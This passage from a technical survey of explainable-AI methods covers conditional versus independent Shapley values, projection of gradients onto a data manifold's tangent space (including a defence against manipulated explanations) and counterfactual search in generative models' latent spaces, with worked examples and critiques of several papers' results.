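The two methods differ only in the third row. If we know only that x₂ = 1, independent replacement still draws x₁ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, whereas conditional replacement sets it to 1.

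With two features, φ₁ is the average of v(x₁) − v(none) and v(both) − v(x₂). For the independent version, this gives φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. For the conditional version, φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 and φ₂ is also 0.25, so half of the credit goes to x₂, which has no effect on the model.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues attribute this objection to Janzing and colleagues and to Sundararajan and Najmi. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed ruling out the problem with an axiom that a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's own properties don't imply this axiom. They guarantee zero for a feature that adds nothing to v, but in the conditional version x₂ adds something, because learning its value raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

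Frye and colleagues reply that conditional values describe the model's dependence on the information in each feature rather than on the feature's place in the formula. When two features are always equal, as with the two thermometers, the models f = x₁, h = x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ agree on all the data. Their independent values are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), while their conditional values are all (0.25, 0.25). Giving identical explanations to models that behave identically on the data requires giving some credit to features a model doesn't use.

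Since an unused feature can receive credit, the values depend on which unused features the explanation includes. A second copy of x₁ would reduce each share to 0.167. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

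The census result is also less conclusive than it looks, because sex can get conditional credit even when nobody has tried to hide anything. This would happen if a model used only working hours and men in the data worked longer hours on average. An auditor can conclude from a nonzero value that the predictions are associated with sex, but still has to find out why. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

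### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Independent replacements are "true to the model" because they give credit only to features the model uses, while conditional replacements are "true to the data" because they let correlated features share credit.

Their example for the model is a bank that has to tell applicants how to reduce their predicted risk of default. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten features with their dataset averages, in rank order, and recorded the change in predicted risk. Following the independent ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one.

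However, the test was almost certain to produce this result. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the independent Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. This is how much the output changes when one sets that feature to its average and leaves the others alone. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the rest, which is the assumption FACE was designed to avoid.

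Their example for the data is a search for the genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. They took real gene measurements from patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Using the conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than using the independent values, because the conditional values assigned importance to relevant genes that the Lasso had left out.

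Switching to an elastic net, which tends to spread its coefficients over correlated features, worked about as well with independent Shapley values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. If the goal is to learn about the world, choosing a suitable model may therefore be easier than using a more complicated explanation.

Chen and colleagues think the independent version is best for most explanations, because most aim to explain the model. That seems right for a linear model, whose behaviour away from the data is simple and predictable. But a neural network's behaviour there can be arbitrary, as the altered census model shows, so an explanation that is true to the model can report behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

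### Groups, causes and latent features

Reporting correlated features as a group can soften the dispute. Aas and colleagues cluster features by their correlations and add up the Shapley values in each cluster. In the coin example, x₁ and x₂ together get 0.5 in both versions. The group's value doesn't show which of the two matters, but we couldn't determine that from the data anyway.

Causal knowledge can separate features that correlation can't. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning on a feature with an intervention that sets it. If x₁ causes x₂, then setting x₁ to 1 also makes x₂ equal to 1, but setting x₂ has no effect on x₁. For the model f = x₁, x₁ gets 0.5 and the unused copy, x₂, gets 0. For h = x₂, each feature gets 0.25, because x₁ influences the prediction through x₂. If a third factor causes both features, the causal values are the same as those computed by treating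 the features as independent.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric Shapley values for data with many features. These keep the conditional distribution but allow only sets of features that fit the causal structure. In the coin example, x₁ always comes before x₂, so x₁ gets the full 0.5 whether the model uses x₁ or x₂.

These methods require knowing what causes what. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to discover this from the data, but data alone often can't show which of two variables causes the other, just as they can't show which of two identical columns is the copy.

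Chen and colleagues suggest a third approach, describing the input by independent underlying factors. The two versions then agree, and changing one factor doesn't produce an unrealistic input. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, attempt something similar for radar images. They train StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates images from a latent vector, and calculate a Shapley value for each number in that vector. They then distribute each value over the pixels in proportion to how strongly each pixel changes with that number.

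The last step brings back the original objection. For the coin, the decoder is D(z) = (z, z), so both features change equally with z and get equal credit, although f = x₁ does not depend on x₂. The evidence for the method is also weak. Hu and colleagues tested it on one dataset, after mixing its result with an ordinary Shapley map. Viewers gave the mixture an average rating of 5.95 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for ordinary Shapley values. Hu and colleagues also claim the best score for infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of a perturbation, but GradCAM scored better in their own results.

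### Estimation methods in 2026

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) compute the conditional version faster for small tables by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN receives a table of examples and some new rows, and predicts the missing column without further training. For each set S, they give it the columns in S and the classifier's scores, and use its prediction as v(S). This follows the same principle as Frye and colleagues' surrogate, but one network handles every set without retraining.

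TabPFN was tested on five versions of real datasets with 7 to 14 features. It was the most accurate method on the three where the model being explained was smooth, and slightly less accurate than tree-based regression on the two where that model was built from trees. On the abalone data with all eight features, its error was 3.3% lower than a VAE's, and it took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though the two methods ran on different hardware.

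One variant gave TabPFN complete examples and left features blank only in the new rows. It was among the least accurate methods. Accuracy improved a lot when the examples had blanks too, which supports the idea that a network needs examples of incomplete inputs to handle them well.

The number of sets remains a severe limit. The census data's 14 features form 16,384 sets, and explaining 162 people took TabPFN about three days, compared with 35 for a tree-based alternative. A text of 500 words has far too many sets for this approach. Some of the statistical work also excludes words. For example, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) assumes that all features are continuous.

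Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, tested whether generative models improve explanations of sequences such as a person's movements. They created artificial data for which they could calculate exact answers to both versions, and compared each method with the version it was meant to estimate. Their error measure is 1 minus the correlation between estimated and exact Shapley values. These are the results for the importance of time windows in three of the datasets:

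| Source of replacements | Gaussian | Skeleton | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random other sequences | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| VAE | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Flow model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Exact conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The VAE did well, but the flow model, another kind of generative model, was no better than copying values from random sequences. Papillon and colleagues conclude that generative replacements help only if the model is accurate. They also show that a method's error depends heavily on which Shapley values it is compared with. On the Gaussian data, replacing missing values with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the exact independent values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. Earlier benchmarks compared every method with the conditional values, so they penalised some methods that accurately estimated the independent ones.

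Surprisingly, the VAE in the table scores better than the exact distribution it is trained to approximate. This is probably because Papillon and colleagues average several replacements and run the classifier once on the result, instead of averaging the classifier's outputs. Their exact answers also use the average replacement, so a VAE whose samples vary too little would come closer to it than five random draws from the true distribution would. But an average of realistic inputs may not be realistic. If a missing feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the classifier receives 0.5. The benchmark's conditional version therefore differs slightly from the one Frye and colleagues defined, and it may favour generative models that miss some of the variety in the data.

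It also treats the method of weighting similar examples as an estimate of the independent version, although Aas and colleagues designed it to estimate the conditional one. The method's errors of 0.47 to 0.51 on these three datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well it estimates the conditional version.

On real data, where no exact answers exist, Papillon and colleagues used two standard measures based on removing features. For a model that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk, replacement with values from random sequences scored best on one measure, and replacement with the average scored best on the other.

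## Projecting gradients onto the directions in which data vary

Inpainting and Shapley values need replacements for missing features. A gradient doesn't, but it includes the classifier's slope in directions in which real data don't vary. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold's tangent space removes this part.

Let P be the matrix that projects vectors onto the tangent space at x, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

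∇f = P∇f + (I − P)∇f.

A small change v in the input changes the score by about ∇f · v. This product depends only on P∇f when v lies in the tangent space, and only on (I − P)∇f when v is perpendicular to it. P∇f therefore keeps all the gradient's information about small, realistic changes. P is hard to find because nobody knows the exact manifold of a real dataset.

### Estimating the tangent space from neighbours

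If the data are dense enough, the differences between an input and its nearest neighbours point almost along the manifold. Local principal component analysis (local PCA) finds the main directions of these differences:

1. Find the k training examples x₁, …, xₖ closest to the input x.
2. Compute the differences xⱼ − x.
3. Add up the matrices (xⱼ − x)(xⱼ − x)ᵀ.
4. Take the m eigenvectors q₁, …, qₘ of the sum with the largest eigenvalues, where m is the assumed dimension of the manifold. These are the perpendicular directions, each of length 1, in which the neighbours spread out most.
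5. Set P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + qₘqₘᵀ.

In the thermometer room, the input (3, 3) has the neighbours (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5). The differences are (−2, −2), (−1, −1) and (2, 2), so every entry of the matrix in step 3 is 9. Its eigenvalues are 18 for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and 0 for the perpendicular direction. Every entry of P is then ½, so P projects both gradients, (1, 0) and (2, −1), to (0.5, 0.5).

With noisy readings, the neighbours must be neither too close nor too far away. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) analyses this trade-off. If the two thermometers randomly disagree by about 0.1, neighbours within 0.1 of the input mostly reflect this noise. Distant neighbours lie further off the tangent line because of curvature. On a circle of radius 10, a neighbour one unit along the tangent lies about 0.05 off it, but a neighbour four units along lies about 0.8 off.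 *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) concludes that neighbourhood size should be inversely proportional to the curvature, so a single size may not suit a whole dataset.

The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the manifold's dimension, m. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) proves an upper bound on the error of local PCA that is proportional to the neighbourhood's radius. With N examples, this radius is proportional to (log N / N)^(1/m). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2ᵐ times as many examples. That is eight times as many for a three-dimensional manifold, about a thousand times for ten dimensions and about a billion times for 30.

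Which neighbours are nearest also depends on the distance measure. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, compared two measures on three sets of brain recordings. On functional MRI scans, classifiers based on the two measures performed about equally well, but a person's ten nearest neighbours under one measure included only about four of the ten under the other. The classifiers also ranked brain regions differently, though this is a comparison of two classifiers, not of two explanations of the same one. The study doesn't estimate tangent spaces, so it doesn't show whether the projections would differ. Different neighbours can span the same plane, as any neighbours in the thermometer room do, but on sparse or strongly curved data, changing the distance measure could change the projection.

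### Estimating the tangent space from a decoder

An autoencoder can estimate the tangent space even where an input has no close neighbours. The Jacobian J of a decoder D is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂Dᵢ/∂zⱼ, with one row per input feature and one column per latent number. Each column shows how the decoded input changes when one latent number increases slightly. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) uses these columns as a basis of the tangent space.

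To project a vector v, one looks for the combination of columns, Ja, that is closest to it. Minimising ‖v − Ja‖² gives the equation JᵀJa = Jᵀv, so a = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀv and

Pv = Ja = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀv.

For the thermometers, D(z) = (z, z), so J is the column (1, 1)ᵀ and JᵀJ = 2. The gradients (1, 0) and (2, −1) both give Jᵀv = 1, so a = ½ and the projection is (0.5, 0.5), as before. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ makes the projection independent of the scale of the latent space. With the decoder D(z) = (10z, 10z), for example, Jᵀv = 10 and JᵀJ = 200, so a = 1/20 and the projection is the same.

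The inverse exists only if no column of J is a linear combination of the others. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) gives the same condition for a decoder's outputs to form a smooth manifold with as many dimensions as the latent space. An autoencoder with more latent dimensions than are needed to represent the data may violate this condition. One can then use a singular value decomposition of J to find the perpendicular directions in which small latent changes move the output most, and keep only the m strongest.

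Decoder error is harder to correct, because a decoder can reproduce the data closely and still have the wrong derivatives. Suppose the thermometer decoder is D(z) = (z + 0.01 sin(100z), z). Its outputs are always within 0.01 of the true line, but at z = 0 its Jacobian is (2, 1)ᵀ instead of (1, 1)ᵀ. The projected gradients are then (0.8, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6), so the two classifiers get different explanations again.

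*GeoEdit* (2026), an image-editing method, uses a diffusion model to generate neighbours. It makes small random changes to the model's latent vector, generates an image from each changed vector and applies PCA to the images to estimate the directions in which they vary. This requires neither the Jacobian nor dense training data, but the estimate still depends on how well the model has learned the manifold.

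### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

Anders and colleagues use projection to counter deliberate manipulation of explanations. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × sex + 0.1 × income, where sex is 1 for men and −1 for women and income runs from 0 to 1. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes sex look negligible.

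The tax rule confines the data to a plane spanned by the directions (1, 0, 0), a change in sex, and (0, 1, 0.4), a change in income with the matching change in taxes. With these as the columns of J, the projection formula gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the altered score, so sex is again the dominant feature.

Anders and colleagues prove that the same trick works for any classifier and any target explanation. Another classifier always exists that makes the same predictions everywhere on the manifold and has a gradient close to the target. If the manifold has m dimensions and the input has n features, the predictions on the manifold fix only m components of the gradient, leaving the other n − m free. After scaling so that no component exceeds 0.5 in size, the mean squared difference from the target is at most m/n. For a digit image with 784 pixels and a manifold of 30 dimensions,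 this bound is 0.038.

The theorem doesn't provide a formula for altering a neural network. Anders and colleagues therefore continued to train an existing network to minimise

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖h(x) − t‖²,

where g is the original network, g̃ the altered one, h(x) the altered network's explanation and t the target, a picture of the number 42. The constant γ determines how much the explanation matters relative to the outputs. They did this for handwritten digits, for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and for small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10). The explanations came to resemble the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

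The predictions changed slightly, so the experiments don't quite achieve the perfect agreement of the theorem. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the digits and clothing and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the photographs.

To project the explanations, Anders and colleagues chose a different estimator for each type of data:

| Data | Estimator | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | Plane through the nearest neighbours | 30 dimensions, neighbours chosen by pixel distance |
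| Colour photographs | Decoder Jacobian with a singular value decomposition | A separate autoencoder for each class, about 48 hours on four GPUs |

The nearest neighbours of a colour photograph were different pictures instead of small variations of the same one, so a plane through them would not have been tangent to the data manifold. The autoencoder was a VQ-VAE, which rounds each latent vector to the nearest entry in a learned list. The decoder is therefore never trained on the vectors between entries, which is a reason to be cautious about its derivatives. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove their estimate correct only for an ideal autoencoder.

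After projection, the original and altered networks had similar explanations, and the 42 largely disappeared. The maps were also less noisy. Anders and colleagues then trained a network to alter the projected explanation directly, as an attacker who knows about the projection could. The attack was much less successful, even when they more than doubled γ. This makes sense because the projected gradient describes how predictions change along the manifold, so altering it everywhere means altering predictions. But an attacker only has to match the predictions at the available examples, and errors in the estimated tangent space leave further room for manipulation.

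The projection also works with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. The images along this line may be unrealistic. Anders and colleagues use the input's tangent space for every image on the line, which is an approximation if the manifold is curved. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, instead choose the baseline so that the explanation lies as much in the tangent space as possible. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* replaces the straight line with a path through a VAE's latent space.

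### Measuring how much of an explanation lies in the tangent space

Bordt and colleagues wanted to know how far ordinary explanations already follow the manifold. They could measure this on their VAE-generated digits, whose tangent spaces are known. They used an auxiliary classifier to label the digits, trained a new classifier on them and calculated

share in tangent space = ‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

for each explanation E. The share is 1 if the explanation lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A random vector scores about √(m/n), which is √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1 for these digits.

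The average share was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The share is a ratio of lengths, so 0.31 means about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) similarly found that classifiers' gradients often point away from an image generator's tangent space.

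Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, all had larger shares in the tangent space than the plain gradient on six datasets. None of the three was best on every dataset. The tangent space was known exactly for only two datasets, the digits and an enlarged version of them. For the other four, Bordt and colleagues passed real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions.

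One of these four results is doubtful. The reported random baseline for chest X-rays is 0.20, but the reported sizes (7,168 latent numbers and 57,344 pixels) imply 0.35. The plotted shares run from about 0.15 to 0.40. If the sizes are right, explanations of the X-ray classifier may be no closer to the manifold than random vectors.

They also asked 30 students to compare pictures of explanations. The students judged the part of an explanation inside the tangent space more structured than the part outside it in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never preferred the outside part. Between two explanations of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger share inside the tangent space 315 times and the other 143 times. For colour photographs, they said 217 times that Input × Gradient highlighted the object better than the gradient, and 36 times that the gradient highlighted it better.

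The students judged appearance without considering what the classifier used. The comparison on photographs is also flawed because multiplying by the pixels can make the object's outline visible in the explanation even if the classifier ignores the object.

### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training slightly changes each training image in the way that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the result. On the generated digits, this raised the average share of the gradient that lies in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68. The share also rose on the three other datasets that Bordt and colleagues tested.

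Their extended version tracks the share during ordinary training. The share starts at the random level, rises quickly and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevents the decline.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. If one adds small random noise u to an input, the score changes by about ∇f · u. The average squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖² for noise in all directions and to ‖(I − P)∇f‖² for its off-manifold part. The ratio of the two,

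‖(I − P)∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

is exactly 1 minus the square of the share in tangent space. A gradient therefore lies close to the manifold if and only if the classifier is relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. For the thermometers, the ratio is 0.5 for the gradient (1, 0) and 0.9 for (2, −1).

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier still has to respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Off-manifold sensitivity is less useful for this, so training can reduce it with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues add that too much robustness can affect both accuracy and the gradients. Adversarial training also produces a different classifier, so it can't be used to explain one that is already deployed.

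### Alignment does not guarantee a correct explanation

An explanation can lie entirely in the tangent space and still have nothing to do with the classifier. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space has a perfect share of 1. They therefore consider alignment necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and recommend also checking that randomising the network's parameters changes the explanation.

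The same paper shows that a test can favour a pixel ranking made without using the classifier. The remove-and-retrain benchmark deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the remaining pixels and measures the loss of accuracy. On the generated digits, a ranking based only on the tangent space did better than every explanation method. This is plausible for digits on a blank background, where the pixels that vary are mostly the ones that matter. If the images also contained an irrelevant object, the tangent space would include changes to that object too.

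Projection can also remove the real reason for a prediction. Bordt and colleagues construct data along a winding curve whose segments run alternately parallel and perpendicular to the first coordinate, x₁. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, and a perfectly accurate network has a gradient that always points along x₁. On about half of the data, this gradient is perpendicular to the curve, so the projected gradient is zero even though x₁ is the only feature the network uses. Bordt and colleagues use the example to prove a different point, that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that gradients align with the data manifold.

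The loan example has the same problem. Sex takes only the values −1 and 1, so the applicants lie on two separate lines, one for each sex. A small realistic step can change income and taxes but not sex. Strictly, the tangent space has only one direction, and projecting onto it gives sex an attribution of zero. Anders and colleagues avoid this by projecting onto the plane that contains both lines. Local PCA would usually miss that plane. The values for sex differ by 2 and incomes differ by at most 1, so a woman's nearest neighbours are all women, and the projected explanation would not reveal the discrimination.

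## Searching a decoder's latent space for counterfactuals

A projected gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. A counterfactual needs a change large enough to alter the prediction, and a long step along the tangent to a curved manifold leaves the manifold. With a decoder, one can make a large change by taking many small steps in the latent space and decoding the result, which will be about as realistic as the decoder's other outputs.

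### The search and its first step

Let E be the encoder, D the decoder and f the classifier's score for the target class. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the input as z = E(x).
2. Decode z and run the classifier on D(z).
3. Change z slightly in the direction that raises the score, with a penalty for distance from x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier predicts the target class, then return D(z).

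In other words, one looks for the z that minimises

loss(f(D(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, D(z)).

This is the earlier formula for counterfactuals with D(z) in place of x′. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses one formula for both searches, which reduces to the earlier one when the decoder is replaced with the identity function.

By the chain rule, the gradient of f(D(z)) with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. A step of size η adds ηJᵀ∇f to z, and the decoded input changes by about J times as much:

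D(z + ηJᵀ∇f) ≈ D(z) + ηJJᵀ∇f.

In the thermometer room, J = (1, 1)ᵀ and the classifier g has gradient (2, −1). Then Jᵀ∇g = 2 − 1 = 1 and JJᵀ∇g = (1, 1), so both readings rise together. The other classifier, with gradient (1, 0), gives the same step. Starting from (3, 3), both searches reach the alarm at (4, 4).

Unlike the tangent projection, this step has no factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ to cancel the decoder's scale. With the decoder D(z) = (10z, 10z), the step is (100, 100) for the same η. With several latent numbers, the scale can also change the direction. If D(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂) and the classifier's gradient is (1, 1), the search moves by (100, 1), so it changes the first feature far more than the second, although the classifier is equally sensitive to both. A search that found the true minimum of the formula would avoid this distortion, but these methods usually stop as soon as the prediction changes.

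Distance can be measured between inputs or between latent vectors. A slightly rotated digit differs from the original in many pixels, even though a person would call the change small. *CF-OPT* (2024) therefore suggests the squared latent distance ‖E(x) − z‖² when distances between inputs mean little. It also restricts z to a plausible region of the latent space, because a decoder accepts any vector. For example, the thermometer decoder turns z = 1000 into (1000, 1000), which satisfies x₁ = x₂ but is far outside the range of room temperatures.

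### REVISE: advice for rejected applicants

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues used this search to advise people a classifier had rejected (*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, 2019). Their method, REVISE, usually takes its decoder from a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier.

Joshi and colleagues tried REVISE on credit clients who a classifier predicted would default the next month. For one client, REVISE lowered the highest bill of the past six months from 2,240 to 1,549 and raised the most recent bill from 2,050 to 2,060. As they acknowledge, the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one. Their results for a second client contain the same contradiction, along with a most recent payment of 6,210 and a highest payment of 639. The VAE's approximation of the data manifold was too rough to exclude these impossible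 records.

REVISE's advice also involved more changes. With a linear classifier, it changed a median of nine features, compared with two for an earlier method by Ustun and colleagues. But the earlier method's advice to the first client was to raise the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) also finds that searching a latent space doesn't guarantee few changes to the input, because one latent number can influence many features. *Latent-CF* (2020), which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, describes this approach as slower than changing features directly but simpler than adding realism penalties to a search in the input space.

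Joshi and colleagues keep a feature such as sex fixed by training a model of the other features given that one, and then searching only over the others. They did this with data on twins, where the task was to predict whether a newborn would die within a year. One suggestion reduced the mother's previous births from eight to one, which is impossible, though they did not intend the suggestions as practical advice.

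Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish black hair from blond in photographs of faces, one of them only on black-haired men and blond women. They then used REVISE to change the predicted hair colour, and a third classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It had changed in 43% of cases for one hair classifier and 17% for the other.

They conclude that REVISE can expose a classifier's bias. However, the main text and the appendix differ on which classifier was trained on the biased set. If the appendix is right, the biased classifier produced fewer gender changes and the conclusion fails. The 17% is also hard to interpret because the VAE was trained on photographs in which most blond people were women, so it may have changed the gender even if the classifier used only hair.

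### ABELE: a local rule in the latent space

REVISE needs the classifier's gradient. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, describe a method, ABELE, that needs only its predictions and therefore also works for random forests. It resembles LIME, but it creates the altered copies in a latent space:

1. Encode the image as a short vector, with 4 numbers for handwritten digits, 8 for pictures of clothing and 16 for small colour photographs.
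2. Generate many vectors near it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates. Some must decode to images of the predicted class and some to images of other classes.
3. Reject any vector that a second network, the discriminator, considers invalid.
4. Decode the rest and record the classifier's predictions.
5. Train a decision tree to predict these classes from the latent vectors.
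6. Find the rule in the tree that covers the original image, and the most similar rules that lead to another class.
7. Generate new vectors that satisfy these rules and decode them as examples and counterexamples.

The discriminator comes from the adversarial autoencoder that ABELE uses in place of a VAE. It is trained to distinguish encoded images from samples from a simple distribution, while the encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Users can't interpret a condition such as "latent number 3 is below 0.7", so ABELE shows them pictures instead of the rules. In one example, the images that the classifier labels as nines have a closed loop at the top, and it labels an image with a gap in the loop as a four.

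Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the local model agrees with the classifier on the generated neighbours. ABELE's tree did better than LIME's linear model for random forests on all three datasets, but slightly worse for neural networks. ABELE also produces a heat map by comparing the image with its examples. To test the map's stability, Guidotti and colleagues added noise to the images and measured how much the map changed relative to the image, so lower scores are better. For neural networks, ABELE scored 0.38 on digits, 0.46 on clothing and 0.58 on photographs, while LIME scored between 1.49 and 1.90. A plain gradient map scored 0.39, 0.42 and 0.47, which is better than ABELE on two of the three datasets, although Guidotti and colleagues claim that ABELE outperforms existing methods.

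### Flows: an exact encoder

A VAE reconstructs its input only approximately. Dombrowski and colleagues instead use a normalizing flow, whose steps are all invertible, so D(E(x)) = x for every input. The latent space then has as many dimensions as the input space, and the decoder can also produce unrealistic inputs, so the search needs another way to avoid them.

Suppose the two thermometers differ by a little random noise, and a flow represents them as

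D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + 0.01z₂, z₁ − 0.01z₂),

where z₁ is the temperature and z₂ is the noise. For the gradient (2, −1), Jᵀ∇g = (1, 0.03) and JJᵀ∇g = (1.0003, 0.9997). The off-manifold part of the step is only 0.0003 in each reading. The factor of 0.01 enters once when the gradient passes back to the latent space and again when the step returns to the input space. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a flow fits the data well, the off-manifold part of the step shrinks to zero as the layer of data around the manifold becomes thinner.

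They first tested the search on points along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the curve was 2.34 when they followed the gradient in the input space and 0.01 when they followed it in the flow's latent space.

On real images, they turned fours into nines, changed hair to blond and made healthy chest X-rays look like cases of an enlarged heart. They used no distance penalty. The search started at the original image and stopped when the classifier was 99% confident in the target class. For faces, the average distances from the original were:

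| Search | Distance in pixels | Distance in the latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the input space | 2.84 | 473.72 |
| Gradient in the latent space | 19.10 | 138.35 |

The adversarial example is the better counterfactual by pixel distance, since it is almost seven times closer to the original than the image with a new hair colour, but it is more than three times further away by latent distance. The faint noise is a very unlikely change under the flow, while a new hair colour is an ordinary one.

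Separately trained, simpler classifiers agreed with the new labels much more often for the latent-space counterfactuals than for the adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the pictures resemble the target class, but it doesn't establish that the original classifier relies on the features that changed.

Every layer of a flow must be as large as the input, so flows need too much memory for large images. For these, Dombrowski and colleagues used StyleGAN, which generates faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. A GAN has no encoder, so they had to estimate the latent vector for each photograph and could no longer reconstruct the photograph exactly.

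### Diffusion models guided by the classifier

A diffusion model can replace the decoder. The method adds noise to the original picture, and the model removes it step by step. Each step also shifts the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class. The denoising pulls the picture towards realistic images, and the classifier determines which one results.

The amount of noise limits how much the search can change. With only a little noise, the original shape may stay in place, so the search can alter only textures. A lot of noise makes it possible to draw a different object, but also erases details unrelated to the prediction.

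Another difficulty is that the half-finished pictures are noisy, and a classifier trained on clean photographs may have unreliable gradients on them. One solution is to have the diffusion model estimate the finished picture at every step, and to compute the classifier's gradient for that estimate. This takes more computation, and early estimates tend to be blurry. As in the harbour seal experiment, the result also depends on the random noise, so a single guided picture is weak evidence.

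### Comparing the result with the decoded original

If the decoder can't reproduce the input, encoding and decoding it may change the prediction before the search begins. Suppose a faulty pair of thermometers reads (3.6, 2.9). The score g is 2 × 3.6 − 2.9 = 4.3, which sets off the alarm. The earlier autoencoder averages the readings and returns (3.25, 3.25), whose score of 3.25 doesn't set it off. A search for a counterfactual without an alarm would stop immediately, and its result would suggest that the room needs to be cooler, even though the prediction changed because the decoder removed the disagreement between the thermometers.

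The credit experiment may contain a similar error. Joshi and colleagues ran REVISE on the linear classifier with four values of λ between 0.00001 and 10. The average movement in the latent space ranged from 0.007 to 0.48, but the average distance from the original client stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. Most of that distance was probably reconstruction error, since the distance hardly changed with how far the search moved. REVISE lists every difference between the original client and the decoded result as a recommended change, so some of its nine changes may be reconstruction errors by the VAE.

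ABELE's autoencoders also lose a lot of information. On new images, the root-mean-square reconstruction error was 43.6 for digits and 45.1 for colour photographs, apparently on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For the photographs, this was more than twice the error on the training images. ABELE computes its heat map by subtracting decoded examples from the original image, so the map mixes reconstruction errors with the differences that are supposed to explain the prediction.

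Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with VAEs and GANs by comparing the counterfactual with the decoded original. For one face, the GAN failed to reproduce a raised arm, and for another it altered a detailed background. Both errors also appear in the decoded original, so subtracting one decoded image from the other largely cancels them. One should also run the classifier on the decoded original, because if its prediction differs from the prediction for the real input, the search is explaining a different decision.

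For a diffusion model, the corresponding baseline is the picture it produces from the same noise without guidance from the classifier. Changes that appear in both pictures come from the diffusion model alone.

### When the picture describes the decoder

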